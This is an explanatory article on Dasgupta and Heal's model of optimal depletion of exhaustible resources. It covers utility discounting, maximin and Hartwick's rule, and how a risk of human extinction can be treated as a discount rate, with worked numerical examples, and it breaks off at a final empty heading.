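# Dasgupta and Heal's model of optimal resource depletion, and extinction risk as a discount rate

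## The depletion problem and the two texts behind it

The Dasgupta–Heal model is a mathematical model of how fast an economy should use up a resource that it cannot replace, such as oil. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal published it in 1974 in "The Optimal Depletion of Exhaustible Resources" in the *Review of Economic Studies*. Its best-known result is that a planner who gives less weight to the well-being of later generations may choose a path on which consumption eventually falls toward zero, even if the economy could have supported a steady standard of living forever. In their 1979 textbook, *Economic Theory and Exhaustible Resources*, Dasgupta and Heal justified the lower weight by the possibility that later generations will never exist, rather than by impatience. Climate economists and philosophers have since taken up that idea, often outside the study of resource depletion.

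The 1974 paper grew out of a public argument. Two years earlier, Donella Meadows and colleagues had written *The Limits to Growth* for the Club of Rome, a private association of scientists, officials and business people. In the standard run of their computer model of the world economy, growth ended in collapse within about a century. The oil crisis followed in late 1973. According to Groth (2007), these events prompted economists including Robert Solow, Joseph Stiglitz, and Dasgupta and Heal to study non-renewable resources in depth.

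The *Review of Economic Studies* published several of their papers in a symposium in 1974. Solow worked out what a planner who cared only about the worst-off generation would do. Stiglitz studied economies with population growth and technical progress. Tjalling Koopmans contributed a short piece, "Proof for a Case where Discounting Advances the Doomsday", about people who cannot live below a minimum level of consumption. Such a population must eventually die out if it depends on a fixed stock, and Koopmans proved that a planner who discounts the future chooses an earlier date for this than one who does not. Dasgupta and Heal set out the general problem, in which the economy has machines and buildings as well as a stock in the ground.

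### Discounting utility and discounting consumption

All of this work uses utility, a number that represents how well off people are at a given level of consumption. The tradition goes back to the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey, who asked in 1928 how much a nation should save. Ramsey built on classical utilitarianism, which defines the good as the expected sum of utilities over time and across generations. By the early 1960s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, his paper had become the natural starting point for the welfare economics of the long run.

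Discounted utilitarianism still sums utility over time, but it weights utility at date t by e^(−δt), where δ is the utility discount rate, also called the rate of pure time preference. With δ at 1% a year, utility enjoyed a century from now counts for 37% as much as the same amount today, whether people then are rich or poor.

Wealth enters through a different parameter, η, the elasticity of marginal utility. It measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as a person gets richer. When consumption rises by 1%, the value of one more unit falls by about η%. In a thought experiment by the economist Anthony Atkinson, someone carries a little money in a leaky bucket from a person who has £50,000 to a person who has £20,000. How much may leak out before the transfer stops being worth making? By the formula in Greaves's *Discounting for climate change*, an answer of 60% implies an η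 of 1, and an answer of 80% implies an η a little over 1.7.

Putting the two parameters together yields the consumption discount rate, the rate at which an extra unit of future consumption loses value:

r = δ + ηg

Here g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per head. In Greaves's comparison, the French Lebègue Report of 2005 sets δ at zero, η at 2 and g at 2% for horizons of less than thirty years, which makes the consumption discount rate, r, 4%. An extra euro of consumption near the end of those thirty years is then worth about 30 cents now. The report gives the people who will receive the euro the same weight as people alive today, and discounts it only because they are forecast to be richer. In 2008 William Nordhaus used the same η and g with a δ of 1%, which raises r to 5% and lowers the euro's value to about 22 cents. Only this further reduction comes from giving less weight to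 later people's well-being. If consumption were forecast to decline, ηg would be negative, and r could fall below δ or even below zero. Dasgupta, writing on climate change in 2008, therefore treats the consumption discount rate as something to derive from a forecast and an ethical view, not a number an analyst may simply pick.

The moral dispute is only about δ. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, held in *The Methods of Ethics* that a person's happiness is worth the same whenever that person lives. Ramsey called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weakness of the imagination. A. C. Pigou, the Cambridge economist who founded modern welfare economics, wrote that "our telescopic faculty is defective", meaning that people see future pleasures as smaller than they really are.

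Neither Sidgwick nor Ramsey ruled out discounting entirely. Sidgwick allowed an exception because the effects of present actions on posterity are more uncertain, as is the existence of the people those actions would affect. Ramsey discounted utility at a constant rate in a later part of the 1928 paper. Some years earlier, in a talk to the Apostles, a private Cambridge discussion society, he had said of the eventual death of everything that "its present value at compound discount is almost nothing". Dasgupta (2023), in *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, finds it impossible to tell whether Ramsey had changed his mind or had merely made his views more presentable for a journal. He is persuaded by the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's alternative reading, that Ramsey was giving a personal discount rate in the talk and the rate proper to public decisions in the paper.

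Defenders of a positive δ mostly object that a zero rate would demand too much saving. Kenneth Arrow calculated that, on plausible-looking assumptions, it would require people to save more than two thirds of their income for successors who would be richer anyway. Greaves records two replies. The first is that a higher η also lowers the required saving, without changing δ. The second is that Arrow's objection seems to count against a duty to maximise total value, rather than against the claim that later utility is worth as much as present utility. The second reply seems right, but it doesn't solve Arrow's problem for a planner who does want to maximise value.

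### Eating a cake

The simplest depletion problem has no production at all. A society owns a stock S of something it can eat, the stock neither grows nor spoils, and the planner has only to decide how much to eat when. Economists call this the cake-eating problem. The planner maximises

∫ e^(−δt) u(c) dt, with total consumption over all time no greater than S.

Under the best plan, moving a little consumption from one date to another brings no gain, so the discounted value of an extra unit, e^(−δt) u′(c), must be the same at every date. Since the factor e^(−δt) shrinks at rate δ, marginal utility u′(c) must grow at rate δ. Marginal utility rises by η% for each 1% fall in consumption, so consumption must fall at rate δ/η.

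If δ = 2% and η = 2, consumption falls by 1% a year. For total consumption to add up to S, the society must eat 1% of the remaining cake each year. Consumption falls to half its starting level after about seventy years and to 5% after three hundred, but it never reaches zero. People living in year 100 consume 37% as much as the first people did, so an extra slice would do each of them more than seven times as much good. The planner still doesn't shift any cake to them, because the weight on their utility has fallen to about 0.135, which exactly cancels the difference.

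The example also separates the two kinds of discounting more sharply than any growing economy can. With g = −1%, the formula for r gives a consumption discount rate of 2% − 2% = 0. The rate must be zero because a slice saved today is still one slice later. The planner discounts only the utility of the people who eat the cake, not the cake itself, and this utility discounting alone makes each generation poorer than the one before.

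Setting δ to zero does not straightforwardly protect later generations. The condition then requires equal consumption at every date, but the only equal share a finite cake can provide forever is zero, which is the worst possible plan. Any unequal plan can be improved by spreading the cake more thinly over more time, so there is no best plan. Many theorists have accepted a positive δ on technical grounds because of arguments like this. Greaves cites Dasgupta's answer that, for such purposes, an arbitrarily small positive number will do. That is true in the cake problem, but as δ gets smaller, the first generation's consumption approaches zero.

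### Adding capital

In *Production with Exhaustible Resources*, the seventh chapter of their textbook, Dasgupta and Heal (1980) start from the observation that exhaustible resources such as oil are normally inputs to production, not goods that people consume directly. A society can therefore turn part of what it produces from the resource into capital and leave that to its successors, which the cake-eaters cannot do.

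In the 1974 model the economy has a stock of capital K and a stock of the resource S. At each moment it extracts a flow R and produces output F(K, R), which the planner divides between consumption C and new capital:

dK/dt = F(K, R) − C

dS/dt = −R, with S never below zero.

The planner chooses C and R at every date to maximise the same discounted integral of utility as before. Several assumptions simplify the problem. Population is constant, so the planner does not have to decide how many people there should be. Extraction costs nothing, so the only drawback of using a barrel today is that it will not be available later. In the basic version, the planner knows the size of the stock and expects no new technology. The model has no subsistence minimum, so the population survives however close to zero the planner lets consumption fall, and Koopmans's doomsday cannot occur.

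Whether the finite stock matters depends on F. The earth is full of materials nobody has a use for, and, as Dasgupta and Heal remark, no one worries that the supply of these is finite. A resource poses a problem only if it is essential, meaning that the economy can produce nothing without it, so F(K, 0) = 0 however large K is. They add that it is not easy to judge whether a given resource is essential, because the answer depends in a complex way on the economy's production possibilities.

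The answer depends mostly on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the resource becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital, producers raise the ratio of capital to resource by σ%. Economists usually work with production functions in which σ is constant, and these behave quite differently when σ is above 1 than when it is below 1.

- With σ = 2 and equal weights on the two inputs, output is (½√K + ½√R)². Set R to zero and a quarter of K remains. The economy can live without the resource, which is therefore inessential.
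- With σ = ½ and equal weights, output is 2KR/(K + R). No amount of capital can push this above 2R, so total output over all time can never exceed 2S. However cleverly the planner invests, the economy is in the end eating a cake.
- With σ = 1 the function takes the Cobb–Douglas form, K^α R^(1−α). The resource is essential, since output is zero when R is zero, but there is no ceiling on what a unit of it can yield. If α is three quarters, an economy that halves its use of the resource can keep output unchanged with 26% more capital, and it can repeat the exchange as often as it likes.

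The Cobb–Douglas case is the one in which the planner's ethical choices matter. The resource is indispensable, yet Solow showed that a constant standard of living can be sustained forever if α is greater than 1 − α. Under that condition, a planner who lets consumption dwindle does so by choice.

Sinn (1981), in *The Theory of Exhaustible Resources*, reviewed the textbook alongside a volume edited by Murray Kemp and Ngo Van Long, and found that the two pairs disagreed about whether σ is as high as 1. Kemp and Long defended the Cobb–Douglas form, in which σ equals 1, by appeal to the Inada conditions, standard assumptions about how production functions behave at the extremes. Dasgupta and Heal argued from elementary thermodynamics that σ may well be below 1 when resource use is very low. Sinn sided with them, writing, "I do not see how Inada can withstand thermodynamics." His view is hard to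 dispute, because a function that allows a fixed output from an ever smaller flow of energy is a modelling convenience. If σ is below 1, Sinn points out, a resource-using economy cannot survive without technical progress.

### Which text says what

The 1974 paper and the 1979 book differ on the point people now cite them for, though later writers tend to conflate the two.

The 1974 paper includes an event of unknown date, but it is the discovery of a substitute rather than human extinction. The substitute is a new technology that frees the economy from its dependence on the old resource. Dasgupta and Heal ask how a planner should run down the stock while waiting for it, and when the planner can legitimately handle the uncertainty by simply raising the discount rate. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1981) returned to the question in *Resource Depletion Under Technological Uncertainty*, where the unknown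 was again the arrival date of a new technology. Unlike extinction, a discovery leaves people alive to whom it may matter how much capital and oil their predecessors left.

The 1974 paper also offers little defence of discounted utilitarianism. Dasgupta and Heal adopt it and leave other ideas of justice between generations to Solow's symposium paper and to Dasgupta's article "On Some Alternative Criteria for Justice between Generations", published the same year in the *Journal of Public Economics*.

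The extinction argument is in chapter 9 of the 1979 book, titled "Measurability, Comparability and the Aggregation of Intergenerational Welfares". The chapter begins with the point that a competitive market can be efficient and still distribute welfare badly. The problem is worse between generations because, in Sinn's summary of these pages, even under ideal conditions the market provides for future people only as far as present people care about their heirs. An explicit rule for weighing generations is therefore necessary. Dasgupta and Heal quote Sidgwick's passage, with its exception for the uncertain existence of posterity, and turn the exception into a rule that weights each generation's utility by the probability that it will exist. They reach this rule by imagining a person who must choose a plan without knowing which generation they will belong to, in a world where every generation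 is the same size and lives for a single period.

Depletion comes up again only in chapter 10. That chapter has exactly the same title as the 1974 paper, "The Optimal Depletion of Exhaustible Resources", which may be how the confusion started.

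## Why discounting drives consumption toward zero, and what maximin does instead

An economy with capital can provide for later people by leaving oil in the ground, or by using the oil now and investing the output in machines. An optimal plan must save the right amount in the right form, and each requirement yields an equation.

### Two conditions for an optimum

Suppose the planner takes one unit of consumption away from people this year and invests it. A year later the economy has the unit back, plus a return equal to the marginal product of capital, F_K, which is the extra yearly output from one more unit of capital. If the plan is already optimal, this switch brings no gain, so F_K must equal the consumption discount rate, δ + ηg. Rearranged, this gives

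growth rate of consumption = (F_K − δ)/η.

Consumption rises as long as capital earns more than the discount rate δ, and falls once it earns less. A stored cake earns nothing, so the cake-eaters' consumption falls at the rate δ/η from the first day.

The second condition governs whether society saves by investing in capital or by leaving the resource in the ground. A barrel extracted today adds F_R, the marginal product of the resource, to output, and if society invests that output, it earns a return of F_K. A barrel extracted later adds whatever F_R is at that time. The planner is indifferent between the two only if F_R grows at the rate F_K. Economists call this Hotelling's rule, after Harold Hotelling, who derived it in 1931 for the owner of a mine.

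Dasgupta and Heal assume constant returns to scale, so that doubling both inputs doubles output. Both marginal products then depend only on the ratio of capital to resource use, x = K/R. If f(x) is output per unit of resource, then F_K = f′ and F_R = f − xf′, and Hotelling's rule becomes

−x f″ (dx/dt) = f′(f − xf′).

The elasticity of substitution for such a function is σ = −f′(f − xf′)/(x f f″). Substituting it leaves dx/dt = σf, or

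growth rate of K/R = σ × F/K.

So each unit of the resource is combined with more and more capital, which lowers the return on capital. Neither δ nor η appears in this second equation. It describes efficient use of the stock, and a planner who cares only about the worst-off generation must satisfy it too.

### Where the return on capital ends up

Since the ratio of capital to resource use, K/R, rises without limit, how distant generations fare depends on how far the marginal product of capital, F_K, falls. Proposition 8 of the 1974 paper classifies the outcomes by σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and the resource.

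If σ is below 1, the return falls to zero and total output over all time is finite. Consumption then goes to zero under any plan, and ethical choices can affect only the timing. If σ is above 1, the return never falls below a positive floor, because capital can produce without the resource. Consumption then grows forever if δ is below the floor and falls toward zero if δ is above it. In the earlier example with σ = 2 and equal weights, the floor is 25% a year.

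In the Cobb–Douglas case, where σ = 1, the second condition has an exact solution:

F_K = α / (a + (1 − α)t),

where a is the ratio of capital to output at the start. The return falls slowly, but it has no floor. Whatever positive δ the planner has chosen, F_K eventually drops below it, and consumption declines every year from then on. The rate of decline approaches δ/η, so the economy ends its life as a cake-eater.

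The result does not depend on the Cobb–Douglas form. Asheim and Mitra (2008), in *Sustainability and discounted utilitarianism in models of economic growth*, consider a broad class of production functions in which capital and the resource are both essential but consumption can stay constant at a positive level. Discounted utilitarianism drives consumption toward zero for all of them, even if each generation counts for almost as much as the one before. The discounting compounds, so a tiny difference in weight between successive generations becomes a very large one between people a few thousand years apart.

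### Solow's constant path

Maximin, the rule that makes the worst-off generation as well off as possible, leads to a quite different plan. Suppose a Cobb–Douglas economy holds output constant at Y, invests a fixed amount m every year and consumes the rest. Its capital at date t is K + mt, where K is the initial stock, so it can keep output at Y with a resource flow of

R = Y^(1/(1−α)) × (K + mt)^(−α/(1−α)).

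The total of this flow over all time is finite only if α/(1 − α) > 1, or equivalently α > ½, which is Solow's condition. If it fails, no positive level of consumption can be sustained forever. The worst-off generation then gets nothing in the limit under every plan, so maximin ranks all plans equally.

If it holds, setting total use equal to the stock S gives Y = A m^(1−α), where A depends only on the initial stocks. More investment allows higher output, because the capital that arrives later will spare the resource. But investment also comes out of consumption, which is A m^(1−α) − m. This is largest when m = (1 − α)Y, and the constant level of consumption is then

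C = α × [(2α − 1)S]^((1−α)/α) × K^((2α−1)/α).

The investment level has a simple interpretation. In a Cobb–Douglas economy 1 − α is the resource's share of output, so society invests exactly what the resource earns. John Hartwick saw in 1977 that this works for production functions in general, and the instruction to invest all resource rents is now called Hartwick's rule. Hamilton (1995), in *Sustainable Development, the Hartwick Rule and Optimal Growth*, gives a short proof. If investment equals F_R R, consumption is F − F_R R, and its rate of change works out as

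F_K (dK/dt) − R (dF_R/dt).

Investing the rents makes the first term F_K F_R R. By Hotelling's rule the second term is the same, so consumption stays constant. The converse also holds, so an efficient path with constant consumption must invest exactly its rents. Withagen, Asheim and Buchholz (2002) defended this claim in *On the Sustainable Program in Solow's Model*. Grainger (2023), in *Sustainability criterion implied externality pricing for resource extraction*, derives a version of the rule for economies in which resource prices also reflect externalities.

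Hamilton shows that when σ is below 1, consumption can fall to zero even if a society follows Hartwick's rule and invests all of its resource rents. He links this to a dispute between environmental economists. Supporters of "weak sustainability" think machines can replace natural resources, while supporters of "strong sustainability" think that some resources have no replacement and that investing the rents is therefore not enough.

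The result also depends on capital never wearing out. In Solow's path, capital grows forever while output stays constant. If machines wear out at even 1% a year, upkeep takes all of the output once the capital stock reaches a hundred times yearly output. Without technical progress, no positive level of consumption is then sustainable. Aseev, Besov and Kaniovski (2016), in *The Optimal Use of Exhaustible Resources Under Non-constant Returns to Scale*, prove that the discounted problem with depreciation has an optimum under general conditions. The contrast between discounting and maximin is therefore sharpest in the special case where capital does not wear out.

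### An illustration in numbers

Such an economy might have α = 0.6, η = 2, capital of 1,000 and a resource stock of 158.1, in arbitrary units. The stock was chosen to give round numbers under the maximin plan, in which output is 100 a year, investment is 40 and consumption is 60, forever. Investing 20 a year instead would support consumption of only about 56, and investing 60 would support about 58.

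In the first year of the maximin plan, the economy uses 2% of its resource stock. After a century, it has five times its initial capital, uses less than a tenth as much of the resource each year as it did at the start, and still has about 45% of the original stock in the ground.

The two conditions also determine the discounted paths once the starting values are set so that the resource just lasts. Yearly consumption is as follows.

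| Year | Maximin | δ = 2% | δ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 62 | 22 |
| 50 | 60 | 98 | 39 |
| 100 | 60 | 90 | 53 |
| 200 | 60 | 52 | 76 |
| 500 | 60 | 5 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 0.06 | 153 |

With δ at 2%, consumption peaks at about 99 around year 56, when the return on capital has fallen to 2%. People keep adding to the capital stock until about year 100, when it reaches about 4,300, and then start consuming it. Consumption falls below the maximin level around year 180.

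Under discounting, everyone born in the first century and a half consumes more than they would under maximin, many of them half as much again. That is a real benefit, and maximin gives it no weight. But people in year 500 get a twelfth of what the same stocks could have given them, and those in year 1,000 get a thousandth. They get so little because earlier generations extracted oil nearly twice as fast at the start and later consumed the capital that should have replaced it, not because of any physical limit.

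The example also shows that Hartwick's rule can mislead as a test of whether an economy's consumption is sustainable. In the first year at δ = 2%, output is about 129, resource rents are 52, and investment is 67. Although investment is well above the rents, the economy could not keep up its consumption of 62, because the most it could sustain was 60. Prices and resource use on the discounted path differ from those on the constant path, so investing more than the rents at one date proves little about what is sustainable.

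Lowering δ to 0.1% delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. Consumption peaks near 160 around year 1,460 and falls back below 60 by about year 5,300. The burden falls on the earliest people, who consume 22 and invest two thirds of their output. They and their descendants consume less than the maximin level for nearly 130 years.

### Starting poor

Maximin looks attractive in this economy partly because the constant consumption level, 60, is close to what the first generation would have chosen for itself. With one eighth of the capital (125 instead of 1,000), the constant level falls to 30, and capital is so scarce that an extra unit would earn 24% in the first year. If the first generation gave up one unit of consumption, it could raise every later generation's by about 0.08 a year.

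Maximin rejects the exchange because the people making the sacrifice would become the worst-off generation, and no gain to others, however large or long-lasting, can make up for that. Solow recognised the problem that, under maximin, a society that starts poor must stay poor. This seems a serious fault on common-sense grounds, since most parents in poor countries would gladly make a sacrifice on far worse terms.

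### Not discounting at all

Setting δ to zero removes the eventual decline, because the return on capital never falls below zero. Consumption then rises forever, if an optimum exists. In the cake problem none did, and here the answer depends on η. Tapan Mitra studied the general question in 1980. For Cobb–Douglas production the requirement is

η > α/(2α − 1),

which is 3 when α = 0.6. With a lower η, the planner cares too little about the poverty of the early generations. Any feasible plan loses to another that starts lower and grows for longer. At η = 2 there is accordingly no best plan, and as δ shrinks the first generation's consumption heads toward zero. It is already down to about 12.5 when δ is 0.01%.

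A higher η produces an optimum, but it may not be one that anybody would want. At η = 4, the first people consume about 18, and their descendants take about 1,500 years to reach the 60 that everyone could have had from the beginning. This is an especially severe case of Koopmans and Arrow's objection to zero discounting.

The sacrifice may even be impossible, since real people, unlike those in the model, cannot live below a minimum level of consumption. *Why wait?* (2026), a comparison of decisions about waiting in biology, economics and machine learning, restates the standard growth model with a subsistence floor. Near the floor, people can barely save, and consumption growth approaches zero. If the floor in the numerical example were 25, people could not follow the paths that start at 18 or 22.

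In *The malleability of undiscounted utilitarianism as a criterion of intergenerational justice*, Asheim and Buchholz (2003) reply that zero discounting does not by itself require heavy saving. For important classes of technologies, any efficient path on which consumption never falls is the unique undiscounted optimum for some utility function. With η = 10 and δ still at zero, for instance, the first generation in the example consumes about 43, and consumption passes 60 after about 280 years. As η rises further, the plan approaches maximin.

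The mathematics is right, but the same η also governs transfers between people alive today. In the leaky-bucket experiment, an η of 10 means that a transfer from the person with £50,000 to the one with £20,000 is worth making even if 99.99% of the money leaks out, which few people believe. Someone who picks η only to get a tolerable savings rate is no longer using it to express a view about inequality, and will have trouble defending the number in other contexts.

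### Growth first, then equality

Treating generations equally also faces a logical obstacle. One natural requirement is that swapping the consumption levels of two generations leaves a plan exactly as good as before. Another is the Pareto principle, by which a plan is better if it improves things for someone and harms nobody. In a productive economy, the two together rule out every path on which consumption ever falls. But Kaushik Basu and Mitra proved in 2003 that no numerical measure of welfare can satisfy both.

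Asheim and Mitra's "sustainable discounted utilitarianism" discounts the future only when the present generation is no better off than later ones. In that case, the value of a plan is a weighted average of the present generation's utility and the value of everything that comes after, as in ordinary discounting. If the present is better off, its utility is ignored and only the future counts. The ethical principle behind this is modest. If the present makes a sacrifice that benefits all later generations equally, and is still better off than they are, the sacrifice cannot make the plan worse.

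Asheim and Mitra prove that, in the depletion model, the optimum under this rule is the best discounted plan among those in which consumption never falls. If capital is productive enough initially, consumption grows for a while and then stays constant forever. Otherwise it is constant from the start. They point out that this outcome fits the view of John Rawls, and of Dasgupta and Heal in their textbook, that giving up present consumption for the future makes more sense in poor societies, while equality should come first in rich ones.

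In the numerical example, the rule avoids the collapse. The planner's choice depends on how much a unit saved today adds to the consumption that society can sustain forever. With capital of 1,000, it adds 2% of a unit a year, so a planner with δ at 2% or more gives every generation 60. With capital of 125, it adds 8%, so this planner would begin with growth, which maximin could not do.

When the present is better off than the future, maximin gives a planner no reason to accept an extra benefit to the present, even if it leaves later people no worse off. The rule's purpose of protecting the worst-off generation explains this odd result but doesn't quite justify it.

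The rule also doesn't protect the first generation from a low δ. At 0.1%, consumption in the example starts near 21, slightly lower than under ordinary discounting at the same rate. It climbs for about 460 years and then stays near 106. Whether the first generation gets 60 or 21 still depends on δ, which the rule doesn't determine.

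## How a risk of extinction becomes a discount rate

These criteria leave the value of δ open, but we can derive one from the risk of extinction by using Dasgupta and Heal's mathematics for events whose date is unknown.

### From an uncertain date to a rate

Suppose an event will arrive at an unknown date T. Its hazard rate h is the chance per year that it happens now, given that it has not happened yet. If h is constant, the chance that the event has not happened by date t, called the survival probability, is e^(−ht). The chance that the event arrives in a short interval dT around T is h e^(−hT) dT.

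Until T, people consume and enjoy utility as before. At T the economy still has some capital K and some of the resource S, and W(K, S) stands for the most utility that anyone can get out of them from then on. The planner's expected total is

∫ h e^(−hT) [U(T) + e^(−δT) W(K, S)] dT,

where U(T) is the discounted utility that people have enjoyed up to T. Integrating the first part by parts gives

∫ h e^(−hT) U(T) dT = ∫ e^(−ht) e^(−δt) u(c) dt.

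The left side is an integral over the dates at which the event might come, and the right side is an integral over the dates at which people consume. The two are equal because utility at date t counts if and only if the event comes after t, which has probability e^(−ht).

The two exponentials multiply to e^(−(δ+h)t). Apart from the effect of W, the planner therefore acts as if the event could never happen and the utility discount rate were δ + h. If δ is zero, a hazard of 1% a year gives utility at every date the same weight as a δ of 1% with no hazard. If the hazard changes over time, the rate at date t is δ + h(t).

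### What the event leaves behind

Proposition 9 of the 1974 paper shows that the planner can ignore W and simply add the hazard to δ if and only if the capital and resources left at the event have no value afterwards. W is then a constant that no plan can affect. If they do have value, the planner has a reason to save some for after the event, which a higher discount rate does not account for.

The discovery of a substitute, the event Dasgupta and Heal had in mind, will usually fail this test. A cheap new source of energy might make oil worthless, but most machines would still be useful. If the new source met only part of the demand, the oil would keep some value too. By Proposition 10, if the leftover resource keeps its value, a planner who uses the shortcut extracts too much too soon.

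Proposition 12 gives the general version. For capital, the correction to the earlier condition for optimal saving works out as

F_K = δ + ηg + h(1 − W_K/u′).

W_K is what one more unit of capital would be worth just after the event, and u′ is what a unit is worth just before it. If capital becomes worthless, the full hazard rate is added to the discount rate. If its value doesn't change, the hazard doesn't affect the discount rate. If survivors would need capital more than people do now, the hazard makes the planner more patient.

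The cake-eaters show how much this matters. With δ = 2% and η = 2, they ate 1% of the remaining cake each year. Now suppose they also face a 1% chance each year of an event that can happen only once, and that the planner sums utility over whoever is alive.

| Event | Share of the cake eaten each year beforehand |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| Everyone dies | 1.5% |
| Half the people die and the cake survives | 1.3% |
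| Everyone lives and half the cake is lost | 0.8% |

The shortcut gives 1.5% in every case with an event, but only extinction justifies that figure. When half the cake is at risk, the planner should eat less than if there were no danger, because the survivors will be short of food. A war or pandemic that kills billions but leaves survivors therefore doesn't simply add its hazard to the discount rate, and may even lower the rate.

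Dasgupta and Heal compared their result with Menahem Yaari's 1965 model of a consumer who doesn't know how long they will live. A consumer with no heirs adds the risk of dying to their impatience. A consumer who cares about heirs has a reason to keep some wealth, like a planner whose stocks stay useful after the event. Yaari also showed that a fair annuity cancels the extra discounting, though nobody can sell humanity an annuity against its own extinction. The annuity pays holders an extra return equal to the hazard while they live, and the insurer keeps their money when they die.

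*Why wait?* identifies the risk of never collecting a reward as the most important source of discounting, but mortality alone predicts rates ten to a hundred times lower than those observed in humans and animals. Most everyday impatience must therefore have other causes, so an economist who bases a social discount rate on people's behaviour can't defend it as an allowance for the risk of extinction.

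### The argument of 1979

In their 1979 book, Dasgupta and Heal start with δ at zero, so any discounting of utility has to come from the hazard of extinction. Sidgwick's exception covers uncertainty about the effects of present actions and about whether later people will exist, but their rule uses only the second. That seems the right choice. Doubts about effects belong in the forecast of each effect rather than in a rate that depends only on the date, since a dam may fail next year while buried waste stays dangerous for ten thousand years.

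The argument has five premises.

- Everyone who ever exists counts equally, whenever they are born.
- The planner adds up expected utilities. This requires comparing the welfare of people whose tastes may differ. *Measurability, Comparability and the Aggregation of Intergenerational Welfares* opens with a related point: if one man prefers wine and another beer, giving each what he likes is better than making them share both equally.
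- Never existing counts as a fixed number, which by convention is zero. Since the planner can't affect who exists, any other constant would lead to the same plan. That is convenient, because the simplest utility function with η = 2 is −1/c, which is negative at every level of consumption and would make every life look worse than none.
- The hazard is exogenous, meaning that the planner's choices cannot change it. If they could, the weights would depend on the plan.
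- Nobody lives after the event. The leftover stocks are then worthless to everyone, as Proposition 9 requires.

Expected total utility is then ∫ e^(−ht) u(c) dt. This is extinction discounting, which weights utility only by the probability of survival. The formula has the same form as an impatient planner's, so all the earlier results about depletion hold with h in place of δ.

Dasgupta and Heal's imagined chooser, who doesn't know which generation they belong to, is in what Rawls called an original position. William Vickrey and John Harsanyi had each used this device for a single society, assuming that the chooser has an equal chance of being each member and maximises expected utility. Rawls had discussed extending the original position to generations, but didn't mention extinction.

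If the series of generations is endless, the chooser can't have an equal chance of belonging to each. The probabilities must add up to one, but equal positive probabilities would add up to infinity and zeros would add up to zero. Dasgupta and Heal assume that the chooser has an equal chance of belonging to any generation, provided that generation comes to exist. Suppose there are at most two generations, and the first is certain to live while the second has a 50% chance. The chooser then belongs to the first with probability ⅔ and to the second with probability ⅓, so the second gets half as much weight as the first.

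Another lottery looks just as fair. Chance first determines how many generations there are, and the chooser then has an equal probability of belonging to each. The chooser is certain to be in the first generation if it is the only one, and has an even chance of being in either if there are two. If these two cases are equally likely, the overall probabilities are ¾ and ¼, so the second generation gets a third of the first's weight. This chooser maximises expected average utility, while Dasgupta and Heal's chooser maximises expected total utility.

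In *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018) defend the total by treating existence as part of the gamble. A potential person has a better chance of existing in a larger population. This favours the total only if one accepts that a person who never exists has missed out on something, which many philosophers deny.

### Growing populations and endless futures

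Chichilnisky and colleagues also let generations differ in size, so a generation's weight is its size multiplied by its survival probability. With population growth of 1% a year and an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, the generation alive a century from now gets about two and a half times the weight of the present one. Each person in it still counts for slightly less than a person today, because that generation may never exist.

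For the sum to make sense, they assume that the expected number of people who will ever live is finite. This requires that the population growth rate not stay above the extinction hazard forever. Otherwise, the infinite tail of later generations would be, in their phrase, "wagging the dog" of current policy. They consider the condition obviously met if world population eventually stabilises and extinction in the distant future has some positive probability, however small.

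That is true if the yearly hazard stays above some positive level, but not if it falls toward zero. Suppose the hazard is 1/(100 + t), which is 1% today, 0.5% after a century and 0.1% after nine centuries. Extinction is still certain eventually, but the expected time until it happens is infinite. The chooser's probabilities then can't add up to one, even if the population is constant.

They also assume that utility has an upper and a lower bound. Without an upper bound, utility might double every century, and a hazard of 0.1% would be too small to keep the expected total finite. These bounds are sufficient to keep the total finite, but not necessary. In the depletion example, the utility function −1/c has no lower bound as consumption approaches zero, but its total is still finite at a 2% discount rate because its magnitude grows by only about 1% a year late in the decline.

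Koopmans argued that nobody can rank endless streams of utility consistently without favouring the early ones, and Arrow had accepted this. With both assumptions, the argument does not apply to extinction discounting. Hammond and Arrow discussed writing up the case for extinction discounting together, with Arrow adding any objections he had, but Arrow died in 2017 before they began a draft.

If the rule ranks one plan above another, no change confined to sufficiently remote generations can reverse the ranking. Chichilnisky calls this a "dictatorship of the present". Her remedy, which she and her colleagues offer as a refinement, gives some weight to how people fare in the limit, as time goes to infinity. This weight can be read as the probability that humanity never dies out. Anyone who puts that probability above zero needs some such addition, since the expected population is otherwise infinite.

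### Whether to add utilities

In "Can Preferences for Catastrophe Avoidance Reconcile Social Discounting with Intergenerational Equity?" (2008), Antoine Bommier and Stéphane Zuber questioned the premise that a planner should add utilities. A planner who is averse to catastrophe prefers a likely small loss to an unlikely large one, even when the expected losses are the same. Such a planner considers a history with twice the total utility less than twice as good.

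One function with this property values a history at 1 − e^(−kX), where X is the total utility of everyone who lives in it and k measures the aversion to catastrophe. Suppose every year adds the same positive utility u. An extra unit of utility at date t arrives only if humanity lasts that long, which has probability e^(−ht). But the histories that last that long already contain a large total, so the extra unit also adds less value to them. The weight on utility at date t therefore falls at the rate

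h + ku.

If h is 0.1% and ku is 1%, the planner discounts utility at 1.1% a year, eleven times the hazard. If everyone knew exactly how long humanity would last, this function would give every date the same weight, so the planner isn't favouring people for being born early. Bommier and Zuber could therefore reconcile a substantial discount rate with equal treatment, even when the risk of extinction is very small.

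The trouble is that a catastrophe-averse planner can prefer inequality between generations. Suppose that under one policy, a coin toss decides whether two generations both get a utility of 10 or both get zero. Under a second policy, the toss decides which generation gets 10 and which gets zero. Each generation's prospects and the expected total of 10 are the same under both policies. The planner prefers the second policy, even though it guarantees inequality, because it removes the risk that both generations get zero. Ralph Keeney, who studied catastrophe avoidance in public safety decisions, had already found in 1980 that avoiding catastrophes can conflict with sharing risks fairly.

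This is a serious drawback for a theory meant to support fairness between generations. Someone who would rather the two generations share the same fate needs a function that curves the other way, which makes the discount rate lower than the hazard rate. Simple addition is neutral between the two policies, so it is a reasonable default, though a strong egalitarian will think it too tolerant of inequality.

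### The poverty of improbable survivors

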